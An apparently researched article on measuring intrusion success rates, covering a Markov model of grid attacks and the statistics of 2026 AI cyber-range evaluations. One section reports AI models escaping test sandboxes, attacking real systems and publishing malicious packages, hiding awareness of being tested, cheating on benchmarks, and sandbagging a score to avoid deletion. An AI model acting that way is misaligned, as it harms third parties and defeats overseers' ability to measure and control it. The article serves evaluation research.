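Outkin and colleagues then built a second version from the ATT&CK Evaluations, tests published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE re-enacted an attack by APT-3 against security products from twelve vendors and recorded what each product detected. Outkin and colleagues matched most of their states to steps in these tests and used the share of vendors that detected a step as the probability of detection. In this version, an undetected attacker always advances.

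The three defenders are defined by how much ambiguity each can handle. The weakest responds only to traces already identified as malicious. The middle defender also investigates specific alerts, and the strongest investigates general alerts as well.

SECURE's own experiments supplied the probabilities for two states in the final version, the message to the attacker's server (the command-and-control, or C2, step) and the scan. Pinar and colleagues give these values, based on the emulations and the mathematical models:

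| Step | Condition | Time allowed | Defender detects | Attacker advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Snort inspects every packet | 16 seconds | 0.565 | 0.435 |
| C2 | Snort is overloaded and drops packets | 16 seconds | 0.372 | 0.628 |
| Scan | Fast | 30 seconds | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Scan | Slow | 61 seconds | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The other states kept values from the earlier sources, with a default time of one hour each.

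The experiment lowered the attacker's estimated chance of passing the C2 step from 95 percent in the early model to 43.5 percent. With everything else unchanged, this would lower the chance of reaching Ready in one attempt from 3.9 to 1.8 percent.

In every row of the experimental table, the chance of advancing is one minus the chance of detection. The chain therefore counts every attacker who avoids detection as having completed the step. This slightly overstates the chance of success for the scan, because an attacker who probes half of the 24 devices in random order has about a 5 percent chance of finding none of the four vulnerable ones, even with no lost packets.

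### Defender ability and the last state

The defender's ability made a large difference. In one variant of the attack, Outkin and colleagues found that the attacker reached Ready without interruption about 80 percent of the time against the weakest defender, 10 percent against the middle one and 6 percent against the strongest. The ready fractions against the same three defenders were 100 percent, about 5 percent and 2 percent.

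The version with experimental values showed the same pattern. Pinar and colleagues report that a more capable defender increased the attacker's mean time to success and lowered the ready fraction, while an overloaded Snort had the opposite effects. The attacker also took longer when the attack required more than one field device. The attacker was again certain to succeed against the weakest defender.

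That certainty depends on none of the twelve products having given the weakest defender a detection in Ready, which means the model's attacker never leaves that state. If the twelve are a random sample of products, zero detections out of twelve is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 26 percent. At that rate, the ready fraction in Outkin and colleagues' version would be about 29 percent instead of 100 percent.

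The model's best-known result is that detection matters most in the last state, Ready. Pinar and colleagues found that doubling the hourly chance of detection in Ready, from 0.005 to 0.01, dramatically reduced the attacker's time there, while improvements in other states had much smaller effects. They concluded that looking for malware on the control network would be the best use of defenders' money. The analysis used the early values from experts and the literature because SECURE had little experimental data at the time.

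This follows from the formula for the ready fraction, because doubling detection in Ready halves the average stay there, from 200 hours to 100. With the other values from the early model, the ready fraction falls from 67 to 50 percent. At the higher detection rate in Outkin and colleagues' table, raising detection in Ready from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the ready fraction from 17 to 9 percent, while the same increase in Move lowers it only to 16 percent.

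But better detection in Ready does not change the mean time to success, which stays at 100 hours. It helps mainly against an attacker who gains access and then waits, perhaps to coordinate several attacks, because one who attacks immediately leaves the defender little time to detect the intrusion. SECURE's grid experiments ran the malware for two minutes, and at a detection rate of 5 percent an hour, the defender would have about a 0.2 percent chance of detecting it in that time.

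Outkin and colleagues also note that a defender who relies on the last state has no further chance if detection there fails. Their comparison of two attack variants supports this. Against the strongest defender, the first variant had a 67 percent chance of being detected in Ready, and the second had a 42 percent chance. But the first reached Ready uninterrupted about 20 percent of the time and the second only 6 percent, because the defender was worse at detecting the first in earlier states.

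### How errors combine

With Snort inspecting every packet and a fast scan, the attacker passes both measured steps with probability 0.435 × 0.31 = 0.135. To find the error in a product of independent estimates, an experimenter can divide each standard error by its estimate, square the results and add them:

(s/p)² ≈ (s₁/p₁)² + (s₂/p₂)²

If each probability rested on 40 independent runs, the standard errors would be 0.078 and 0.073, or 18 and 24 percent of the estimates. The standard error of the product would then be 30 percent of its estimate. With only two steps, the 95 percent interval for the product would already run from about 0.06 to 0.21, a more than threefold range.

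With 1,000 runs of each step, the interval would shrink to about 0.12 to 0.15. It would then exclude 0.195, the result when Snort is overloaded.

Changing the detection threshold by two alerts would move the result as far as the whole sampling error from 40 runs. The SECURE team chose the threshold by judgment, counting ten or more alerts in 16 seconds as a detection of the C2 traffic. If alerts arrive at random, as in the team's mathematical model, a pass rate of 0.435 implies an average of about 10.2 alerts. A threshold of eight alerts would then reduce the pass rate to 0.20 and the product of the two steps to 0.06, while a threshold of twelve would increase them to 0.67 and 0.21.

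Small errors in the probability of each step matter more when an attack has more steps. If an attack has nine steps and the attacker passes each with probability 0.90, the whole attack succeeds 39 percent of the time. At 0.85 per step the result is 23 percent, and at 0.95 it is 63 percent.

That range applies if the estimates for every step are wrong in the same direction, for example because the emulated defender is less alert than a real one. Independent sampling errors partly cancel. If each 0.90 came from about 140 runs, enough for an interval of plus or minus 0.05, the interval for the whole attack would be about 0.32 to 0.45.

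Measuring the steps separately may not save effort. Running nine steps 140 times each takes 1,260 step attempts. The same number would be enough for roughly 200 runs of the whole attack, since many would stop early. Those runs would give an interval of about plus or minus 0.07, which is almost as narrow as the interval from separate steps, and they would require no assumption about how the steps combine.

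Measuring each step separately has a clear advantage when success is rare. If the attacker passes each of nine steps with probability 0.5, the whole attack succeeds about once in 500 attempts. The same effort would cover about 630 complete attacks, of which one would succeed on average. The separate estimates would give the overall probability to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, provided that the steps are independent.

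SECURE did not put uncertainty intervals on its end-to-end results. Pinar told the advisory board in August 2021 that the team was "performing uncertainty analysis on the Markov model itself," but the final report a month later gives each mean time and ready fraction as a single value. Its plot contains many values because the team varied the attacker, the defender and the load on Snort. Their spread shows how the result depends on the scenario, but not how uncertain each value is.

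### Steps that affect each other

Multiplying the average pass rates is correct only if the steps are independent. In the MITRE data for one variant of the attack, nine of the twelve products gave the middle defender a detection at the Execution step, and six gave one at the Address step. If detections at the two steps were independent, 12.5 percent of products would miss both. But if all six products that detected the second step had also detected the first, three of the twelve, or 25 percent, would miss both. If the three that missed the first step had all detected the second, none would miss both.

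A utility usually buys one product rather than a random one for each step. Running the chain separately for each product and then averaging the results would keep each product's strengths and weaknesses together across the steps.

Timing can also connect the steps. The attacker needs the C2 channel while moving through the network, but the model tests it for only 16 seconds. If each further 16 seconds carried the same risk, independent of earlier periods, about 4 percent of channels would survive a full minute. The true figure is probably higher, because a network that produces few alerts in one period is likely to produce few in the next. Longer emulation runs could measure the survival rate directly.

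*A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), a later paper from the US defence research organisation CNA, also centres on repeated chances of detection. In its model, intrusions end very quickly unless attackers are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them. CNA found that the model produced the same distribution of intrusion durations as real data. Pinar and colleagues report no such comparison for SECURE's chain. Their account of the Markov results also does not compare the chain's predictions with complete emulated attacks, although that comparison is the last stage of validation in their own workflow.

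The chain is also memoryless, so the modelled defender learns nothing from a failed attack. Outkin and colleagues give the example of a defender who counts detected attacks and makes drastic changes to the network when the count reaches some number. The attacker's chances then depend on the count as well as on the current state. A modeller can fix this by including the count in the state, but that adds many more states and probabilities to estimate.

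In the early model, the attacker needs about 25 attempts on average and is certain to succeed eventually. If each failed attempt instead made the defender more careful, so that the next attempt was 10 percent less likely to succeed than the last, the attacker's chance of ever reaching Ready would fall from 100 percent to about 33 percent.

Outkin and colleagues model an "eager" attacker, who starts each step as soon as the previous one is complete and begins again in the same way after every detection. A more patient attacker might learn to wait until Snort is overloaded. If Snort is overloaded 10 percent of the time, the eager attacker passes the C2 step about 45 percent of the time on average, while the patient one passes it 63 percent of the time. For the C2 step and the fast scan together, waiting raises the chance of success from 0.14 to 0.195. An experiment that always follows the eager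 script would measure only the lower number.

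## What AI intrusion tests have measured so far

The attacker in SECURE's experiments followed a script, whereas an AI agent chooses each action based on what it has just found, so two runs from the same starting point can soon differ widely. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs at least as much as the SECURE team did, but the main 2026 tests on whole networks gave each leading model only ten or twelve runs.

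### How a range test works

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. Testers place the agent on one machine in a cyber range, a contained network built for attack and defence tests. They give it a goal and let it work without help until it succeeds or uses up its budget, which is usually a number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

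Most of the 2026 figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, a run that uses all of them costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model. A hundred such runs with Opus 4.6 would cost about $8,500 in model fees, so price alone does not explain the small samples.

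Testers count either complete attacks or steps reached, and the choice can change how capable a model appears. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs contributed 96 of the roughly 220 total steps. The other seven averaged about 18, so much of the lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three successes.

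Counting steps lets testers compare models that never finish, but the result depends on where the hard steps are. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record does not show whether a model lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range about industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office-network sections, so its score there is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

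### From three successes in ten to every run

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, so the improvement on The Last Ones is, on its own, weak evidence that the newer version was better. The first completions of Cooling Tower strengthen that evidence.

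The count for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first figure for The Last Ones as 2 of 10 attempts, but the May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. With ten attempts, reclassifying one run changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

Neither range had active defenders, and triggering alerts carried no penalty for the agents. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the agent must gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers strengthened the security controls and did not plant a route for the models to find. Both models, which OpenAI developed, reached that goal each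 time they finished a run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had no successes.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Because both models succeeded in every run, the differences between them appear in time and cost rather than success rate.

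Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several conditions that made the task easier than intended or easier than a real attack:

- Automated software protected individual machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded.
- AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it worked poorly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.
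- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A router error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

The missing Windows feature is an example of the testbed changing the experiment. All 23 successful runs also took place on a network with the faulty router, so they all had whatever advantage it gave. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This should show how much of the success depended on the head start.

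The network was also small and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rates do not apply to the public versions.

### Results from developers and other evaluators

OpenAI also had an outside company, Irregular, test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 percent on ten long attack scenarios, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once. Irregular does not report confidence intervals or how many times each scenario was attempted, so readers cannot tell how precise the 59 percent is.

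In a separate set of evasion tests, the two models scored almost the same, at 52 and 51 percent. A cyber range that nobody is monitoring provides little information about this skill, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy cannot show how often a security team would have stopped it.

Irregular also tested models on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The designers had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" group (39 percent) than of the "Medium" group (30 percent). Human judgments of difficulty may therefore be poor predictors of which challenges a model can solve.

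| Test (2026) | Ranges or scenarios | Attempts per model | Tokens per run | Active defenders | Main result | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, April | The Last Ones | 10 for the leading models | Up to 100 million | None | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | Lowest and highest run |
| AISI, May | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | 10 on each | Up to 100 million | None | Newer Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | Lowest and highest run |
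| AISI, July | Mainly The Last Ones | 10 | Up to 100 million | None | GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 | Lowest and highest run |
| AISI, December | Zero Energy | 12 for each Astra model | Median of 73 million used by GPT-6.2 Astra | None, but automated protection | 12 of 12 and 11 of 11 | Median and fastest run |
| Irregular, for OpenAI | 10 long scenarios | Not given | Not given | Not given | GPT-6 Astra: 59% average | None |

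AISI's charts for The Last Ones shade the area between the lowest and highest run. This band is not a confidence interval, and its width depends on the number of runs. In the April chart, three models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the band would shrink by about a third at that point even if the runs stayed just as variable.

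AISI calculates uncertainty intervals for its narrow tasks, which are self-contained exercises in particular skills. It randomly resamples the tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculates the result each time, so the intervals reflect both the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs. The method needs many tasks to draw from, and in May AISI had only two ranges. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 95 percent confidence intervals for a benchmark that covers one part of an intrusion, in which a model is given a known software flaw and has to exploit it.

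Developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs. One criterion for Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber risk category, is that a model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. The company's November system card, its published safety assessment, places both GPT-6.2 models in this category, and AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating. The definition does not specify how often a model has to succeed, so a model that succeeds in one of ten attempts could meet it as well as one that succeeds in all ten, although a defender would prepare differently for each.

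Independent academic work has been harder to do. *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark of multi-machine networks, attributes this difficulty to limited access to open and reproducible cyber ranges. Most public benchmarks test isolated skills, so they do not measure how an agent finds an exposed system, gets a foothold and moves to other machines.

### The same model can get different scores

Much of the best evidence on repeated runs comes from coding tests, which are easier to repeat than intrusions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for one attempt at each problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. Its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model chooses its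 most likely next token.

Those scores average over 500 problems, so a lucky success on one can offset a failure on another. A test with ten attempts at a single range averages over far fewer results. Scores on a single long task can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model went from 0.10 to 0.70. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where an early difference in approach had more chances to affect later steps. The same could happen in an intrusion with 32 steps.

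*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between attempts at the same task. Swiler and colleagues divided variance in the same way, between input settings and replicates. Attempts can differ because of the model's random word choices, but also because of failed tools, time limits and slow connections.

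#### Memory and lost runs

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* changed only the computing resources, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of coding and other technical tasks. The strictest of six configurations stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory or processor allowance, and the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest configuration.

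Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. At least 2 points of this gain must have come from tasks that had not crashed before. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and try approaches that the limits had ruled out.

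SECURE's overload test treated extra capacity as a way to remove errors. For an AI agent, extra capacity can also change how difficult the task is. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised SWE-bench scores by 1.54 points. Nobody appears to have published the same controlled comparison for a cyber range, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with runs that the infrastructure interrupts. AISI excluded one GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy because of an unrelated fault, so the result is 11 of 11 rather than 11 of 12. Excluding a single run is reasonable, but excluding every interrupted run could bias the result, like the load filters in the overload study. Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted, and runs that are going badly may well take longer.

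AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and could not have fit into four days one after another, so some must have overlapped. If the overlapping runs shared a host computer, its telemetry would help show whether they slowed each other down.

#### Token budget and scaffold

Larger token budgets have improved results on cyber tasks. AISI usually limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with this limit, and all six without it. On the ranges, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

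A token limit could change the measured success rate. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped the same runs at 50 million tokens, the success rate would have been at most 50 percent. The model might have used fewer tokens if it had known about the limit. AISI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

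The scaffold can matter as much as the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that at first only Claude Mythos completed Booz Allen's attack on a live network, but that an inexpensive harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that tests should measure the whole system, including the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber defence services, so it has an interest in emphasising the threat, but AISI also says that its own simple scaffold lowers success rates.

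A test environment can also contain the answers. Cursor, which makes coding software, found that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving an existing fix. When Cursor hid the project histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. AISI reports that it has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An intrusion success rate therefore depends on whether testers read the transcripts and how they count runs that reached the goal by an unintended shortcut.

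### When models under test entered real systems

In several tests in 2026, agents acted against real organisations. Nobody designed these incidents as experiments, but they provide some evidence from outside cyber ranges. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Booz Allen describes how the intrusion reached the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

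By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven runs, all in exercises from the same outside company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

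The incidents show that these models could get into some real systems without anyone planting a weakness for them, but not how often the models would succeed against a typical company. Measuring that rate would require a defined group of targets, a known number of attempts and a record of every success and failure. These incidents came to light because something had gone wrong, and the victims were whichever systems the models happened to reach.

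Rates calculated from the published figures can easily mislead. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one run in 23,500. But the scan covered transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have obtained internet access, not just those where it actually could have or those with a tempting outside target. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

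The 1 in 23,500 figure has far too broad a denominator to be the probability of a successful intrusion. The 80 percent figure is not that probability either, because it measures willingness to act in one artificial situation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to the real world. The seven runs are also not independent, since four of them used the same exercise and target.

One incident also shows that a single outcome can reveal little about a model's behaviour. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped attacking when it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original run alone would have given a much more favourable impression of the model.

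AISI's own incident comes closer to providing a rate. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges in late July. *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, adds that these occurred in 10 of the attempts and that one Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

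Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, but the attempts to break in were unsuccessful. This rate averages over models that behaved very differently, and it covers only two challenges. Counting actions instead of runs would give 19 in 122, or 16 percent, but would treat repeated actions within one run as if they were separate trials.

### Models often recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations 72 percent of the time and disclosed this in 11 percent of interactions. Testers who look only for explicit remarks in the transcript would therefore miss most cases.

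*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models' awareness of being tested rose from 1–2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models. Some models searched the test environment for the program that would grade them. The paper also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

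Ranges contain plenty of clues to their purpose, such as invented companies and networks without staff. In one AISI experiment, an agent confined to a sandbox worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Making a range look more realistic may therefore not be enough to hide its purpose.

Recognizing a test could raise or lower a model's measured success rate. The model might attack more freely because it believes nobody will be hurt. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Or a model might hide its ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

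A model's stated belief is not always a reliable explanation of its behavior. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Evaluators could adapt this method to a cyber range by running the same attack with different clues about whether it is a test, then comparing how often the agent attempts each step and how often it succeeds.

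## Which SECURE methods carry over to AI intrusion success rates

A success rate of 30 percent means little until the evaluator states which model attacked, what it could spend and which networks the figure describes. SECURE's workflow starts with a question that a number can answer, and this step applies to AI agents without change. NIST's draft guidance on automated AI tests has a similar order. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators define their objectives and choose a test, then run it, then analyse and report the results. For an intrusion test, a complete question specifies:

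- the exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on
- the scaffold and tools
- the limits on tokens, time and computing resources
- the starting point, the goal and the defenders
- the number of attempts allowed against each network
- the population of networks that the result should describe

The token budget belongs in this list rather than in the error bars. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on computation changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of progress. An average of the success rates at 10 million and 100 million tokens would not describe performance at either budget.

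The population a success rate describes matters just as much. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An intrusion success rate can likewise describe five particular ranges or small company networks in general.

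The verdicts below apply to estimating such a rate:

| SECURE method | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Directly | Agents vary between runs at least as much as scripted attacks do |
| Sampling many settings | Directly, with ranges as the settings | Success can differ more between ranges than between attempts |
| Telemetry and overload tests | With changes | The host faults are the same, but extra capacity can also make the task easier |
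| Re-runs on other testbeds | With changes | Comparing success rates takes hundreds of runs, so a scripted attack has to do most of the checking |
| Input sweeps | With changes | Evaluators can afford only a few settings |
| Mathematical models | Poorly | No equation predicts what an agent will try next |
| Multifidelity estimates | Poorly so far | They need an inexpensive model that predicts the outcome well |
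| Chained attack steps | Poorly as an overall rate | Agents skip and reorder steps |

### Repeated attempts at one range

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95 percent (Clopper-Pearson) interval for its true success rate runs from 0.07 to 0.65. At a true rate of 0.07, three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, as would three or fewer at a rate of 0.65. If the model failed all ten attempts, the interval would still extend up to 0.31.

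Much of the current statistical guidance for AI evaluations goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For a success rate p from n attempts, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. This normal approximation works well for tests with thousands of questions, but not for ten attempts:

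| Successes | Normal approximation | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.28 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.60 |
| 12 of 12 | 1 to 1 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.76 to 1 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 results, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is suited to small samples, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the Bayesian interval is 0.11 to 0.61.

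Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. That is a fair objection when the aim is to rank models, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous success rate may still prefer the exact interval because its coverage never falls below 95 percent.

More attempts narrow any of these intervals. At a success rate near 30 percent, a margin of plus or minus 10 points takes about 80 attempts, which would cost about $13,600 at the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

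The evaluator should choose the number of attempts, or a rule for stopping, before the first run. If testers stop at the first success and report one divided by the number of attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30 percent will score 52 percent on average. Some stopping rules are sound. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checks its own by completing all 2,000 trials of an evaluation and comparing the conclusions with those from the shortened version. A range test with ten attempts leaves much less room to stop early.

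Lowering the model's temperature to make the runs more alike is also a mistake because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour under study and can shift the average score. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature removes the variation between answers to the same question but triples the smallest achievable variance across questions.

### More ranges or more attempts

Take five invented ranges on which a model succeeds in 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 of ten attempts. The overall rate is 19 of 50, or 38 percent. Its standard error depends on the claim:

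| How the evaluator treats the data | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on these five ranges only | 0.05 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| 50 independent attempts, ignoring the ranges | 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| Five ranges drawn from a population of networks | 0.17 | 0 to 0.84 |

The interval in the middle row is too wide for the success rate on the five ranges, because it includes the differences between them as chance variation, and much too narrow for the success rate on other networks. When NIST compared methods on results from 22 language models, the simple calculation also gave intervals that were too wide for accuracy on the fixed set of questions.

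For the last row, the evaluator calculates one success rate per range, takes the standard deviation of the five rates (0.37) and divides it by √5. The evaluator then multiplies by 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, because five ranges give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The resulting interval extends 0.46 either side of 0.38, cut off at zero because a rate can't be negative. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of ten attempts on one of AISI's two ranges and 3 of ten on the other. With only two ranges the multiplier is 12.7, and the same calculation gives an interval from 0 to 100 percent.

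More attempts would hardly help. In the invented data, the true rates differ between ranges with a variance of about 0.12, and the outcome of a single attempt at a given range has a variance of about 0.14. The formula for settings and replicates applies here, with ranges as the settings:

| Design | Total attempts | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ranges, 10 attempts each | 50 | 0.17 |
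| 5 ranges, 100 attempts each | 500 | 0.16 |
| 50 ranges, 1 attempt each | 50 | 0.07 |

Testing on more ranges averages out the differences between networks, which more attempts at the same ranges cannot do, and gives a better estimate of how large those differences are. But ranges take time to build, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

Generating variants of one range by changing the addresses, passwords and software versions is a shortcut that can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of a similar shortcut on school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary confidence interval was equally wide in both cases,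 so with ten templates its actual coverage fell to about half.

Related tasks are not always so alike. Qiu also studied software-repair tasks from a small number of code repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random. Variants of an intrusion range could resemble either case, but they are probably closer to the mathematics templates if the same planted weakness gives access to every variant.

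The choice of population also changes any forecast about repeated attacks. Suppose an attacker can make ten independent attempts at each network. Using the overall rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.62¹⁰, or 99 percent. Calculating the chance for each range separately and then averaging gives 72 percent, because repeated attempts don't help on a range where the model always fails.

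### Statistical models for a handful of ranges

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related results within a group. On one reading test, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. For intrusion tests, this would mean reporting "50 attempts, 5 ranges". The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides ready-made calculations of this kind.

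With five groups, however, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 0.15 instead of 0.17, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.67, which is too narrow for data from five ranges. Resampling whole groups can also produce intervals that are too narrow. In Qiu's tests with two repositories, nominal 95 percent intervals made this way covered the true value 53 percent of the time.

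Hierarchical Bayesian models are a better choice for small, grouped data. They estimate a rate for each range and the distribution those rates come from, so each range's estimate moves slightly towards the overall average. In a simple version for the five ranges, 0 of 10 becomes about 4 percent and 9 of 10 becomes about 85 percent. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for such models, developed at AISI partly for agent tests with fewer than 20 results each. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only the Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. For the five invented ranges, that model gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

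This interval is narrower than the 0 to 0.84 from the t distribution partly because the model makes more assumptions about how rates vary between ranges. NIST reports that its mixed models, which also separate variation between questions from variation within them, often give tighter intervals but require more assumptions. Five ranges are too few to test those assumptions well, so the evaluator should publish every range's result to let readers try other models.

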